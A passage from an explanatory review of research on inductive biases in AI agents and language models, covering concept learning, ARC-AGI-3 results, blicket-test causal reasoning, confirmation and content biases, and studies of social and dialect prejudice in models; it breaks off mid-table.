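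The results with programs support this. Kumar and colleagues used DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs, to draw the boards with commands such as "move" and "turn left". In one mode, DreamCoder also saved repeated sequences of commands as new routines, one of which drew the same U shape that people had named. The agents then predicted DreamCoder's internal representation of each board, and they showed a clear preference for human boards only in the mode with saved routines. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, and this correlation was stronger with saved routines (p = 0.0034). Agents can apparently acquire the preference without words, although these programs still drew boards that people had shaped.

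A human-like assumption therefore helps on some boards and hurts on others. An agent that expects lines and letters finds the rest of a letter quickly, but the same expectation leads it to uncover white tiles when the pattern is not one a person would expect. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the assumption must hurt performance on some problems, and here it did so on boards that closely resembled the ones where it helped. The evidence for the harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit, since a p-value of 0.021 is less convincing when researchers make this many comparisons. Kumar and colleagues count the worse play on machine boards as a success because they wanted human-like behaviour, but an engineer whose agent had to work on those boards would consider it harmful.

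Sixteen tiles make a very small environment, and collecting enough descriptions for a larger one could be prohibitively expensive. The embeddings also came from RoBERTa, which had already learned from a large amount of other text, so some of the agents' gains may have come from that text rather than from the descriptions of the boards.

### Why a phrase makes a good guess

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, shows how language can supply a preference among rules. The task is to infer a set of numbers between 1 and 100 from a few examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concept C after seeing the examples X₁ to X_K is

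P(C | X₁, …, X_K) ∝ P(C) · P(X₁ | C) · … · P(X_K | C)

If the examples are random members of the set C, each has probability 1/|C|, where |C| is the size of the set. (Ellis also allows for a small rate of error.) Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. The range contains 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers, so the examples are (50/7)⁴ ≈ 2,600 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". But they are more probable still, by a factor of (7/4)⁴ ≈ 9, under "only 2, 8, 16 and 64". Only the prior, P(C), can favour "powers of two" over this list.

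In Ellis's model, a language model proposes up to about a hundred concepts in English, and the prior is higher for concepts that are natural to put into words. Phrases are compositional, so a learner that knows the parts of "prime numbers less than 30" can form the whole. After Ellis tuned the prior on human ratings, the model's predictions came very close to the average judgement of eight people. Expressing the concepts in Python, a programming language, gave a clearly worse fit, even with tuning. Kumar and colleagues' programs had done well when they included routines learned from human boards, so Python's worse fit may be due to which concepts it can express briefly rather than to its being code.

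Tuning the prior on human judgements also improved average accuracy on concept-learning tasks with right and wrong answers. Ellis took the tasks from an experiment in which 1,596 people learned 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes. Because researchers devised those concepts, the tasks probably favour a human-like prior, just as human boards favoured agents trained on human descriptions.

### Explanations and causes

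Descriptions of finished patterns contain little about what causes what. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations could teach agents about cause and effect. The agents entered a room with four objects and had to choose the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, while its shape and texture each matched those of another object. An agent can't find the odd one out by looking at each object separately, because being unique is a relation to all the others.

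During training, a program named the relevant properties of each object as the agent faced it and explained after each choice why that choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these comments as an extra output, much as Kumar and colleagues' agents predicted embeddings, but did not need them in tests. Agents trained with the comments solved over 90% of the tasks in both a 2D and a 3D environment. Without them, agents in the 2D environment learned to use only position and colour, and agents in the 3D one did little better than chance.

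In a second experiment, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. The test then offered three objects that were each unique in one of these ways. Agents without explanations tended to go by colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one property went by that property more than 85% of the time. The rewards were the same in every case, so the explanations acted as an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense. Explanations that named the wrong property would presumably have influenced agents just as much, but this experiment could not test that because all three properties predicted the reward perfectly.

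The third experiment required agents to find out the cause by experimenting. Each episode had four rounds, and the same single property determined the reward in all of them. In each of the first three rounds, the agent could use a magic wand to change the colour, shape or texture of one object. No object was unique at first, so the agent had to create an odd one out and then choose it. If it turned an object red, chose it and got no reward, colour was probably not the property that mattered. The wand did not work in the last round, where the right choice was worth 10 points, compared with 1 in the earlier rounds.

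Changing one property and watching the result is the do() of the lamp example. Agents learned to do this only when they were trained to predict explanations, and they then learned it even when changing one object made a different object unique. The explanations had to be about what the agent had just done. Comments that fit the room but ignored the agent's behaviour helped much less in general and were not enough in this experiment, and comments from other rooms did not help. Giving agents the explanations to read instead of predict did not help either.

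These agents began with no knowledge of language, so pretraining on text cannot explain their gain, though it might explain the gain in Kumar and colleagues' work. But the explanations were unusually informative. In the wand experiment, the explanations given during training identified which property counted. Lampinen and colleagues think that predicting the same information in a non-linguistic form would probably help too. They also point out that forcing a system to follow explanations could do harm in fields that people understand poorly or that are too complex to explain simply.

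### Current agents in worlds without words

The most direct test of structural priors in current language-model agents is a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The games rely on objects, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or conventions such as green for "go", so an agent cannot rely on having read that keys open doors, though it can still assume that one object may change another. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so they also test compositionality.

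For each level, the score is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that needs 20 actions where a person needed 10 scores 25%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the person in question is the second-best of ten first-time players. All the leading models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. With hand-made software for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. It could evidently perceive the games well enough, so the difficulty lay in working out new rules.

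In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the first category of failure it describes, a model correctly understands what an action does but misunderstands the game as a whole. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives an example in which Opus 4.7 had found by the sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to line up the container before dipping it to copy the target picture.

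The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, with a paddle and bricks, although the game was about combinations of keys. Like the players who headed for the princess, it lost because it mistook what it saw for something familiar.

Within months, models had overcome most of these difficulties. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between steps, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its earlier reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves.

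Pretraining on text is unlikely to explain this by itself. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that, as of March 2026, even the newest models did poorly on the first and easiest ARC test if they could not reason before answering. Text may supply the assumptions, but models seem to need further training before they can apply them to something new.

That training may also be narrower than the scores suggest. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules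 in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8.

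## Which errors of human judgement arrive with the same text?

An agent can be right that events have causes and still expect the wrong kind of cause. Suppose the hospital's medicine cupboard opens only when someone swipes a badge and turns a key at the same time. The agent swipes the badge, nothing happens, and it rules out the badge. Its assumption that something opens the cupboard is useful, but it also assumes that one thing is enough. Language models tend to make both assumptions in a test that psychologists devised for children.

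### The Blicket test

The test uses a machine with a light and several objects. Some of the objects are "blickets", which look like the rest but can turn on the light. One blicket on the machine is enough under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule requires every blicket to be on it. The player doesn't know the rule or which objects are blickets, and has to find out by putting objects on the machine and taking them off.

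GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned this into a text game for language-model agents. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. An agent moved one object per step for up to 32 steps, then had to say whether each object was a blicket.

Each of N objects either is or is not a blicket, which gives 2ᴺ possible sets of blickets, and having two rules doubles the number:

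number of hypotheses = 2 · 2ᴺ = 2ᴺ⁺¹

That makes 32 hypotheses for four objects and 512 for eight. A good test eliminates many of them. Information gain measures how much a result reduces the player's uncertainty, and when all the remaining hypotheses are equally likely it comes to

information gain = log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after)

Halving the list therefore gains 1 bit.

Suppose the agent knows that exactly two of the objects A, B, C and D are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two rules, so there are 12 hypotheses. The agent puts A on the machine alone. If the light comes on, the rule must be "any" and A must be a blicket, which leaves three hypotheses, a gain of 2 bits. If the light stays off, nine hypotheses remain, a gain of only 0.4 bits. The light comes on under three of the 12 hypotheses, so the expected gain is about 0.8 bits. Testing A and B together is better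 because it leaves six hypotheses whether or not the light comes on, a gain of 1 bit.

GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program that always takes the step with the highest expected gain. It found all the blickets every time and needed about as many steps under the "any" rule as under the "all" rule. The language models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "all" rule. Some sometimes eliminated hypotheses more slowly than an agent that moved objects at random.

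Poor exploration explained only some of the errors. When the researchers gave the models a record of the ideal program's tests, every model answered better under the "all" rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse under "all" than under "any". In one game, objects 2 and 5 had to be on the machine together to turn on the light. GPT-4o incorrectly wrote that object 2 had turned it on by itself, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket.

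The models were generally good at finding "any" rules, so they had the useful assumption that objects can turn on the light. Their mistake was to expect a single object to be enough.

### Adults, children and a correction

Adults make a similar mistake. In earlier experiments, participants watched a machine that followed one of the rules, then saw it with three new objects. Neither A nor B turned on the light alone, but A and C together did. Only C is a blicket if the rule is "any", but A is one too if the rule is "all". Four-year-olds who had just seen the machine follow the "all" rule tended to conclude that A was a blicket, while adults were much more inclined to stay with "any". When GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models the same evidence as text, most answered like the adults.

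The researchers only speculate that the preference comes from human text, instructions or feedback. They did not vary the training data, so the experiment cannot confirm this or show which stage of training is responsible. Expecting a single cause may be reasonable where most devices work that way, but the evidence in this game should have outweighed that expectation.

Their correction doesn't change the model's parameters. The model writes possible rules as short computer functions, such as "object 6" or "object 0 and object 7". A program discards duplicates and gives each remaining function equal weight, so "object 6" counts no more than "object 0 and object 7" even if the model writes the first twenty times and the second only once. The program then prompts the model for an action that would eliminate as many functions as possible, runs every function against the result, and removes those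 that predicted it wrongly.

With enough hypotheses on the list (the researchers tried up to 96), the agents explored better and did as well under "all" as under "any". The method corrects the weight that a model gives to unlikely rules, but it cannot supply rules that the model never proposes.

### The same test on newer models

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and 306 adults. It used four objects and called the blickets "nexioms", a word that neither people nor models would recognise. To succeed, a player had to identify both the right objects and the right rule.

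| Player | Success under "any" | Success under "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

Each model played only 24 games per rule, but all six did worse under "all", and for most of them the gap is large.

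Under the "all" rule, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. The adults tested earlier, whom the language models resembled, had also only watched. Some of what looked like a fixed adult bias may therefore come from not being able to experiment.

"All" rules are hard mainly for players who begin with single objects and add more, as most people and models do. Samiei and colleagues think these rules are harder because they take more evidence. Under "any", an object that turns on the light alone is certainly a blicket, whereas a pair that turns on the light could do so for several reasons. But the two rules are symmetrical, and a player can get equally strong evidence for "all" by removing objects. Suppose all four objects are on the machine and the light is on. If it goes out when the player removes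 A, the rule must be "all" and A must be a blicket, which leaves three of the 12 hypotheses in the earlier example. The same number remain under "any" when A turns on the light alone.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always solved the basic game under both rules, though its instructions listed the two possible rules. In a harder version, the rule changed without warning. At first A and B together turned on the light, but after three successes only C did. The model got 96 of 110 games right. In 12 of the 14 it got wrong, it had answered before seeing any evidence of the change. When the new rule required three objects together, it was right only 80% of the time even after seeing such evidence. Software that guided its exploration and alerted it to a possible rule change raised this to 100%.

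The preference for "any" has therefore shrunk in the strongest of these models but remained in the weaker ones. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were released in 2025, so current models may well do even better.

### Testing only what fits

A player who expects a single cause may also fail to run the test that would prove this wrong. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes", but still can't tell whether the guess is right. Testing 1, 2, 3 also gets a "yes", which shows that the guess is wrong because those numbers don't fit it.

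Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on this game in *Failing to Falsify*, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Success rates within 45 turns ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model tested more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that didn't, and models that more often tried to disprove their guesses tended to find more rules.

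Reasoning helped the models succeed more often but did not make them less biased. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of guess-breaking to guess-fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Advice that psychologists developed for people worked better. Telling models to try the opposite of their last triple, or to look for two complementary rules at once, raised the reasoning models' average success rate from 42% to 56%.

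Testing triples that fit a guess is useful when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, because such a triple can get a "no" and refute the guess. The strategy fails in Wason's game because the rule is broader than most people's guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues also used mostly broad rules.

### When content interferes with logic

Logic is supposed to depend on an argument's form, not its subject. The argument "all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays" sounds fine but is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not include any students. Far fewer people accept the argument when "are professors" replaces "write essays", although the form is the same. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter a content effect.

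In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and to models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both the people and the models judged arguments more accurately when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. The effect was too small to detect in very simple inferences, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas.

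They also used another of Wason's inventions, the selection task. Suppose the hospital agent has to check the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Each of four cards describes an incident, with "blood" or "no blood" on one side and "gloves" or "no gloves" on the other. The visible sides are "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The agent should turn over "blood" and "no gloves", because only these could reveal a violation. When the rule links odd numbers to capital letters, fewer than 10% of people choose the right cards. Most turn over the odd number and the capital letter, the two things named in the rule.

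In Lampinen and colleagues' version, people and models both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. But the larger models were generally more accurate than people and made different mistakes, so they were not just reproducing people's answers. The researchers suggest that models may do better with realistic rules either because they copy human errors or because predicting mostly believable text teaches them to rely on content.

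The effect has almost disappeared from the best models' judgements of simple arguments. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments and measured

bias = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

The average was 10.8 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B were all below 2. Scores ranged from −13.7 for Gemma 3 27B to +46.9 for a small Llama model.

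The extreme scores probably have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left mostly invalid arguments in the group where logic and belief agree and mostly valid ones in the group where they conflict. Their totals imply that a model that called every argument invalid would get 64 of 82 right in the first group and 20 of 78 in the second, a "bias" of 52 points even though its answers didn't depend on the text. The small Llama model rejected most valid arguments, and Gemma accepted too many invalid ones. The low scores of the best models are more trustworthy, because those models got nearly everything right in both groups.

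The effect has persisted on the selection task. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared rules about duties, including the one about gloves, with arbitrary rules. All nine models did better on duties. With no examples, gpt-oss-120b solved every problem about duties but only 70% of the arbitrary ones, and Qwen3-32B solved 99% of the problems about duties and 60% of the arbitrary ones. The duties were also more familiar than the arbitrary rules, so the experiment cannot show whether the bigger factor was duty or familiarity. Many of the errors came from choosing cards that matched words in the rule and overlooking a "not", as people do.

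### Remembering who won instead of how much

Agents that learn from rewards can make an error that does not involve logic. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral choose between slot machines that always appeared in the same pairs during training. In one task, the pairs paid about $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After each choice, the model saw what both machines had paid. After training, it had to choose between machines from different pairs, without feedback.

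The $18 machine was the better of its pair, and the $21 machine was the worse of a different pair. A player that remembers amounts will choose the $21 machine when offered both. People often choose the $18 machine instead, as a player would if it remembered only which machine usually won. Hayes and colleagues call this tendency relative value bias.

They described the models' behaviour with a formula that mixes the two kinds of memory:

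value = (1 − ω) · absolute + ω · relative

Both terms run from 0 to 1. The absolute term places a reward within the range of all the rewards so far, and the relative term places it within the current pair. If we ignore small variations in the payouts, $18 has an absolute value of 3/21 ≈ 0.14 and a relative value of 1, while $21 has an absolute value of 6/21 ≈ 0.29 and a relative value of 0. The player prefers the $18 machine when ω, the weight on the relative term, exceeds 1/8, so even a small weight is enough to cause the error.

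The fitted ω, averaged over models and tasks, was 0.13 when the prompt only listed the payouts and 0.26 when it also stated how the payouts in each round compared. Adding these comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82%, but lowered it on the later choices from 77% to 73%. In the task with the $18 and $21 machines, a perfect player would choose the machine with the better record against its partner 62.5% of the time. The models chose it 72% of the time with the plain prompt and 93% with the comparisons.

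The bias is therefore useful while the choices stay the same, but harmful when the agent has to apply what it has learned to new ones. The comparisons gave the models no information they could not have worked out from the payouts, so the change in their choices was a framing effect, caused by the wording alone. The models also favoured whichever machine the prompt named first.

The models also gave about three times as much weight to outcomes that confirmed their choices as to outcomes that went against them. In earlier work, the same researchers had almost eliminated relative value bias by asking models to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing. The models in the slot-machine experiments date from early 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how far the results apply to newer ones.

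### Anchors and frames in newer models

More recent evidence covers several other biases, though it comes from written scenarios in which the model makes a single decision. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 management scenarios to seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. The score was

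s = k · (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of points on the answer scale and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, an anchor that moves the average answer from 4 to 6 scores 0.2. Any consistent shift is an error by this standard, which few people would dispute. Other tendencies are more contentious, such as omission bias, the habit of judging harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act.

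Of the six biases, only anchoring, the error in the hospital agent's glove estimate, clearly went in the human direction, and the effect was large. Framing, or describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss, also changed the models' answers, but in the opposite direction to the change usually seen in people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it) tended to go the opposite way too, though less reliably. Kraishan found no sign of the availability heuristic, by which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

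A reversed bias is still a bias, because the answer depends on something irrelevant. Human text contains these errors and also describes them at length, so models may have learned to overcorrect. This is a guess that Kraishan's experiment was not designed to test.

Models that reasoned first were no less biased than their counterparts that did not, and bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned for longer. But they reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, even when allowed 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620. The results are therefore weak evidence about a model that works on a decision for an hour. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering was simpler and looked more promising. It reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, though with so few scenarios this could still be chance (p = 0.057).

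Whether current models show confirmation bias seems to depend on the test. Models leaned in the opposite direction in Kraishan's scenarios, and Abe and colleagues found that matching words explained their models' errors better than confirmation bias did. But Jhaveri and colleagues found the bias in every model that had to choose its own tests. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to revise their beliefs when new evidence conflicts with them, found it in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. For GPT-5.1, the bias was much stronger in problems involving general rules with exceptions than in those involving simpler inherited properties. A model that passes a one-off questionnaire may still show the bias when it has to gather evidence or revise its beliefs, as agents often do.

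## Which social prejudices arrive with the text, and do agents act on them?

The hospital agent walked past a man in uniform because it expected the nurse to be a woman. A machine can learn that expectation just from which words tend to appear near each other, as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017).

### One test for flowers, names and jobs

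The researchers used GloVe, a program that turns each word into an embedding of 300 numbers. It works from counts of the neighbouring words in a huge collection of web text, so words that appear in similar company get similar embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity: it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. How strongly a word w goes with pleasant words rather than unpleasant ones is then

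s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words

To compare flowers with insects, the word-embedding association test calculates

d = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects together. If the flowers average 0.12, the insects −0.06 and σ is 0.12, then d = 1.5. With two groups of equal size d cannot exceed 2, so 1.5 is a strong separation.

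The test imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from such experiments and every time found the same association in the text as in people. The table shows six of the comparisons.

| Groups compared | Associations | d in people | d in text |
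|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Men's and women's names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and the arts | Male and female | 0.82 | 1.06 |

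The effects in the two columns agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable because one column is based on reaction times and the other on words. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises tests of this type for their short word lists and frequent lack of neutral words. Several of the lists here had only eight words per group. Without neutral words, a high d shows that flowers are more pleasant than insects, but not whether flowers are pleasant or insects are unpleasant.

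The embeddings contained accurate information too. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the embeddings associated the names of 50 occupations with female words, and compared this with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90.

The same method therefore recovers a harmless preference, a prejudice and a labour statistic, and its formula does not distinguish between them. The link between nurses and women reflects who does the job, while the link between African American names and unpleasant words reflects how people have written about that group. Caliskan and colleagues conclude that a system that learns language well enough to understand and produce it will also acquire historical associations, some of them objectionable.

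### The same message in two dialects

Researchers have since tested whether language models act on such associations when making decisions, such as whom to hire or convict. Suppose two patients send the hospital agent the same complaint, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. Neither mentions race, and the messages differ only in dialect, so if the agent treats the patients differently, the dialect must be the reason.

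In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) had 12 versions of five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, predict what sort of person would write a given tweet. One set paired tweets in African American English with translations into the standard dialect. In a second set, the tweets in the two dialects differed in meaning. The two sets gave similar results.

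When the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 most strongly associated with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". This is covert bias, which shows in a model's associations or decisions but not in its answers to direct questions. Psychologists usually call it implicit bias. A general bias against non-standard writing cannot explain the pattern, because texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with deliberate noise did not produce it.

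The models also matched the writers to jobs. The jobs they linked least with the dialect, such as professor and economist, mostly required a degree, while the jobs they linked most with it, such as cook and guard, did not.

In two further experiments, the models judged defendants. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives these rates:

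| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The death sentence rates differ by 4.9 percentage points, which makes death sentences about a fifth more frequent for one dialect than for the other. The trials were unrealistic because the tweet was the only evidence, and convicting 62% of defendants on that basis would be wrong whatever their dialect. The experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but the gap could be larger or smaller if the model had real evidence to weigh.

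### Models that pass the direct tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with GPT-4, which looked fair. It correctly identified 98% of the questions about social groups that did not contain enough information to answer. It also treated groups almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a version of the association test that needs no access to embeddings. The prompt lists words from two categories, such as school subjects in the humanities and the sciences, and asks the model to write "girl" or "boy" after each. The score is

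bias = share of the "girl" words that are humanities + share of the "boy" words that are sciences − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to girls and seven to boys. Five of the girls' subjects were humanities and five of the boys' were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. When GPT-4 had to write "black" or "white" after pleasant and unpleasant words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1.

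In one decision task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for a job as an executive and the other as a secretary. It tended to recommend the White candidate as the executive. It also tended to choose Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings.

Across the eight models, the association test found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The models' decisions were also biased for 19, but not the same 19. Asian and Hispanic names had no significant association with unpleasant words, yet GPT-4 still tended to recommend people with such names for lower-status jobs. For body weight and Buddhism, the associations were biased but the decisions showed no significant bias. Decisions about sexual orientation favoured gay candidates. Association tests therefore cannot replace checking a model's decisions, though they give a reason to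 do so.

In the 2024 preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues also measured how closely GPT-4's association scores were related to its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, so filling in a stereotyped list may have influenced the decision that followed.

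The form of the question greatly affected GPT-4's bias. It was less biased, though not perfectly fair, when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study humanities. It also agreed to unfavourable roles more often for members of marginalised groups than for others (0.85 against 0.59, where 1 means always agreeing).

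This may explain why GPT-4 passed the earlier test of 70 decisions, which also had yes-or-no answers. When a model chooses between two similar candidates, their group is almost the only difference, so a slight preference for one group can decide the choice. Employers who want a shortlist will often ask for this kind of comparison.

### "We are" and "they are"

People tend to favour whichever group they belong to and to think worse of outsiders. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models for this tendency by having each write 2,000 sentences that began "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

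Fifty-six of the models could continue a sentence from only "We are" or "They are". All but four of them produced more positive sentences after "We are", and all but six produced more negative ones after "They are". Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 40% of "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 56% of "We are" sentences were positive.

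A positive sentence about "us" is not always prejudiced. One of the models' sentences described a group of talented young people who were doing well, and did not disparage anyone. The negative sentences about "them" are closer to what people usually mean by prejudice.

To test the influence of training data, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned some older models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher for "they" than for "we" before this training and 550% higher afterwards.

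They then repeated the training on a small version of GPT-2 after removing some sentences from the tweets. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us" or half of the negative ones about "them" made little difference. Removing all of both kinds kept the biases at or below their original level, and the preference for "us" almost disappeared. This shows that curating data can prevent fine-tuning from adding a bias. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, where the dataset is far larger and prejudice takes many forms besides sentences about "us" and "them".

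In a preprint with the same title, Hu and colleagues also found this tendency in two large collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. The models favoured "us" and disparaged "them" in both collections, but their users were more hostile to "them" than the models were.

### Do models exaggerate human prejudice?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) draw much stronger conclusions from this research in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. They argue that models amplify human bias instead of merely reflecting it, that bias often gets worse in newer models, and that training on human preferences hides bias without removing it. The paper is a commentary on their own and other people's experiments. It discloses that Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models.

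A model could amplify a bias in its training text. Suppose 90% of the nurses in that text are women, and the model learns this exactly, giving "she" a probability of 0.9. If it always chooses the most likely word, every nurse it writes about will be a woman, and an agent that chooses whom to approach in the same way will never approach a man. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) mentions a real case, in which image-labeling systems were more gender-biased than the images they had trained on.

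The evidence for language models is less clear. Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people, including those from 1933. But the people in those experiments were describing African Americans openly, while the models were responding to a dialect. People's covert stereotypes may also be worse than the ones they admit to. Bai and colleagues note that GPT-4's perfect split between "black" and "white" is more extreme than people's associations, but they warn against directly comparing scores on the two kinds of test.

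Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the same measure to sentences from the web. In human writing, the odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher for "we", and the odds of a negative one were 70% higher for "they". The models' overall figures were higher, at 93% and 115%, which suggests some amplification. Individually, though, 44 of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human average in favouring "us", and 42 did not differ significantly in hostility to "them".

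### Larger, newer and better trained

Most of the evidence that bias is getting worse comes from comparing larger models with smaller ones, not newer models with older ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models showed more covert prejudice about dialect but less overt prejudice about African Americans. Bai and colleagues found stronger associations in larger models, but no relation between a model's size and its bias in decisions. Hu and colleagues found that larger models favoured "us" as much as smaller ones did and were only very slightly more hostile to "them".

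These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show how the models of late 2026 behave. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite more recent work, including a paper on judging character from faces and *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), on prejudices about invented groups. The claim may be true of some biases, but the results on size do not support it as a general rule.

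Most of the evidence for the claim about preference training comes from one comparison. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They rated how favourable each model's strongest stereotypes were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
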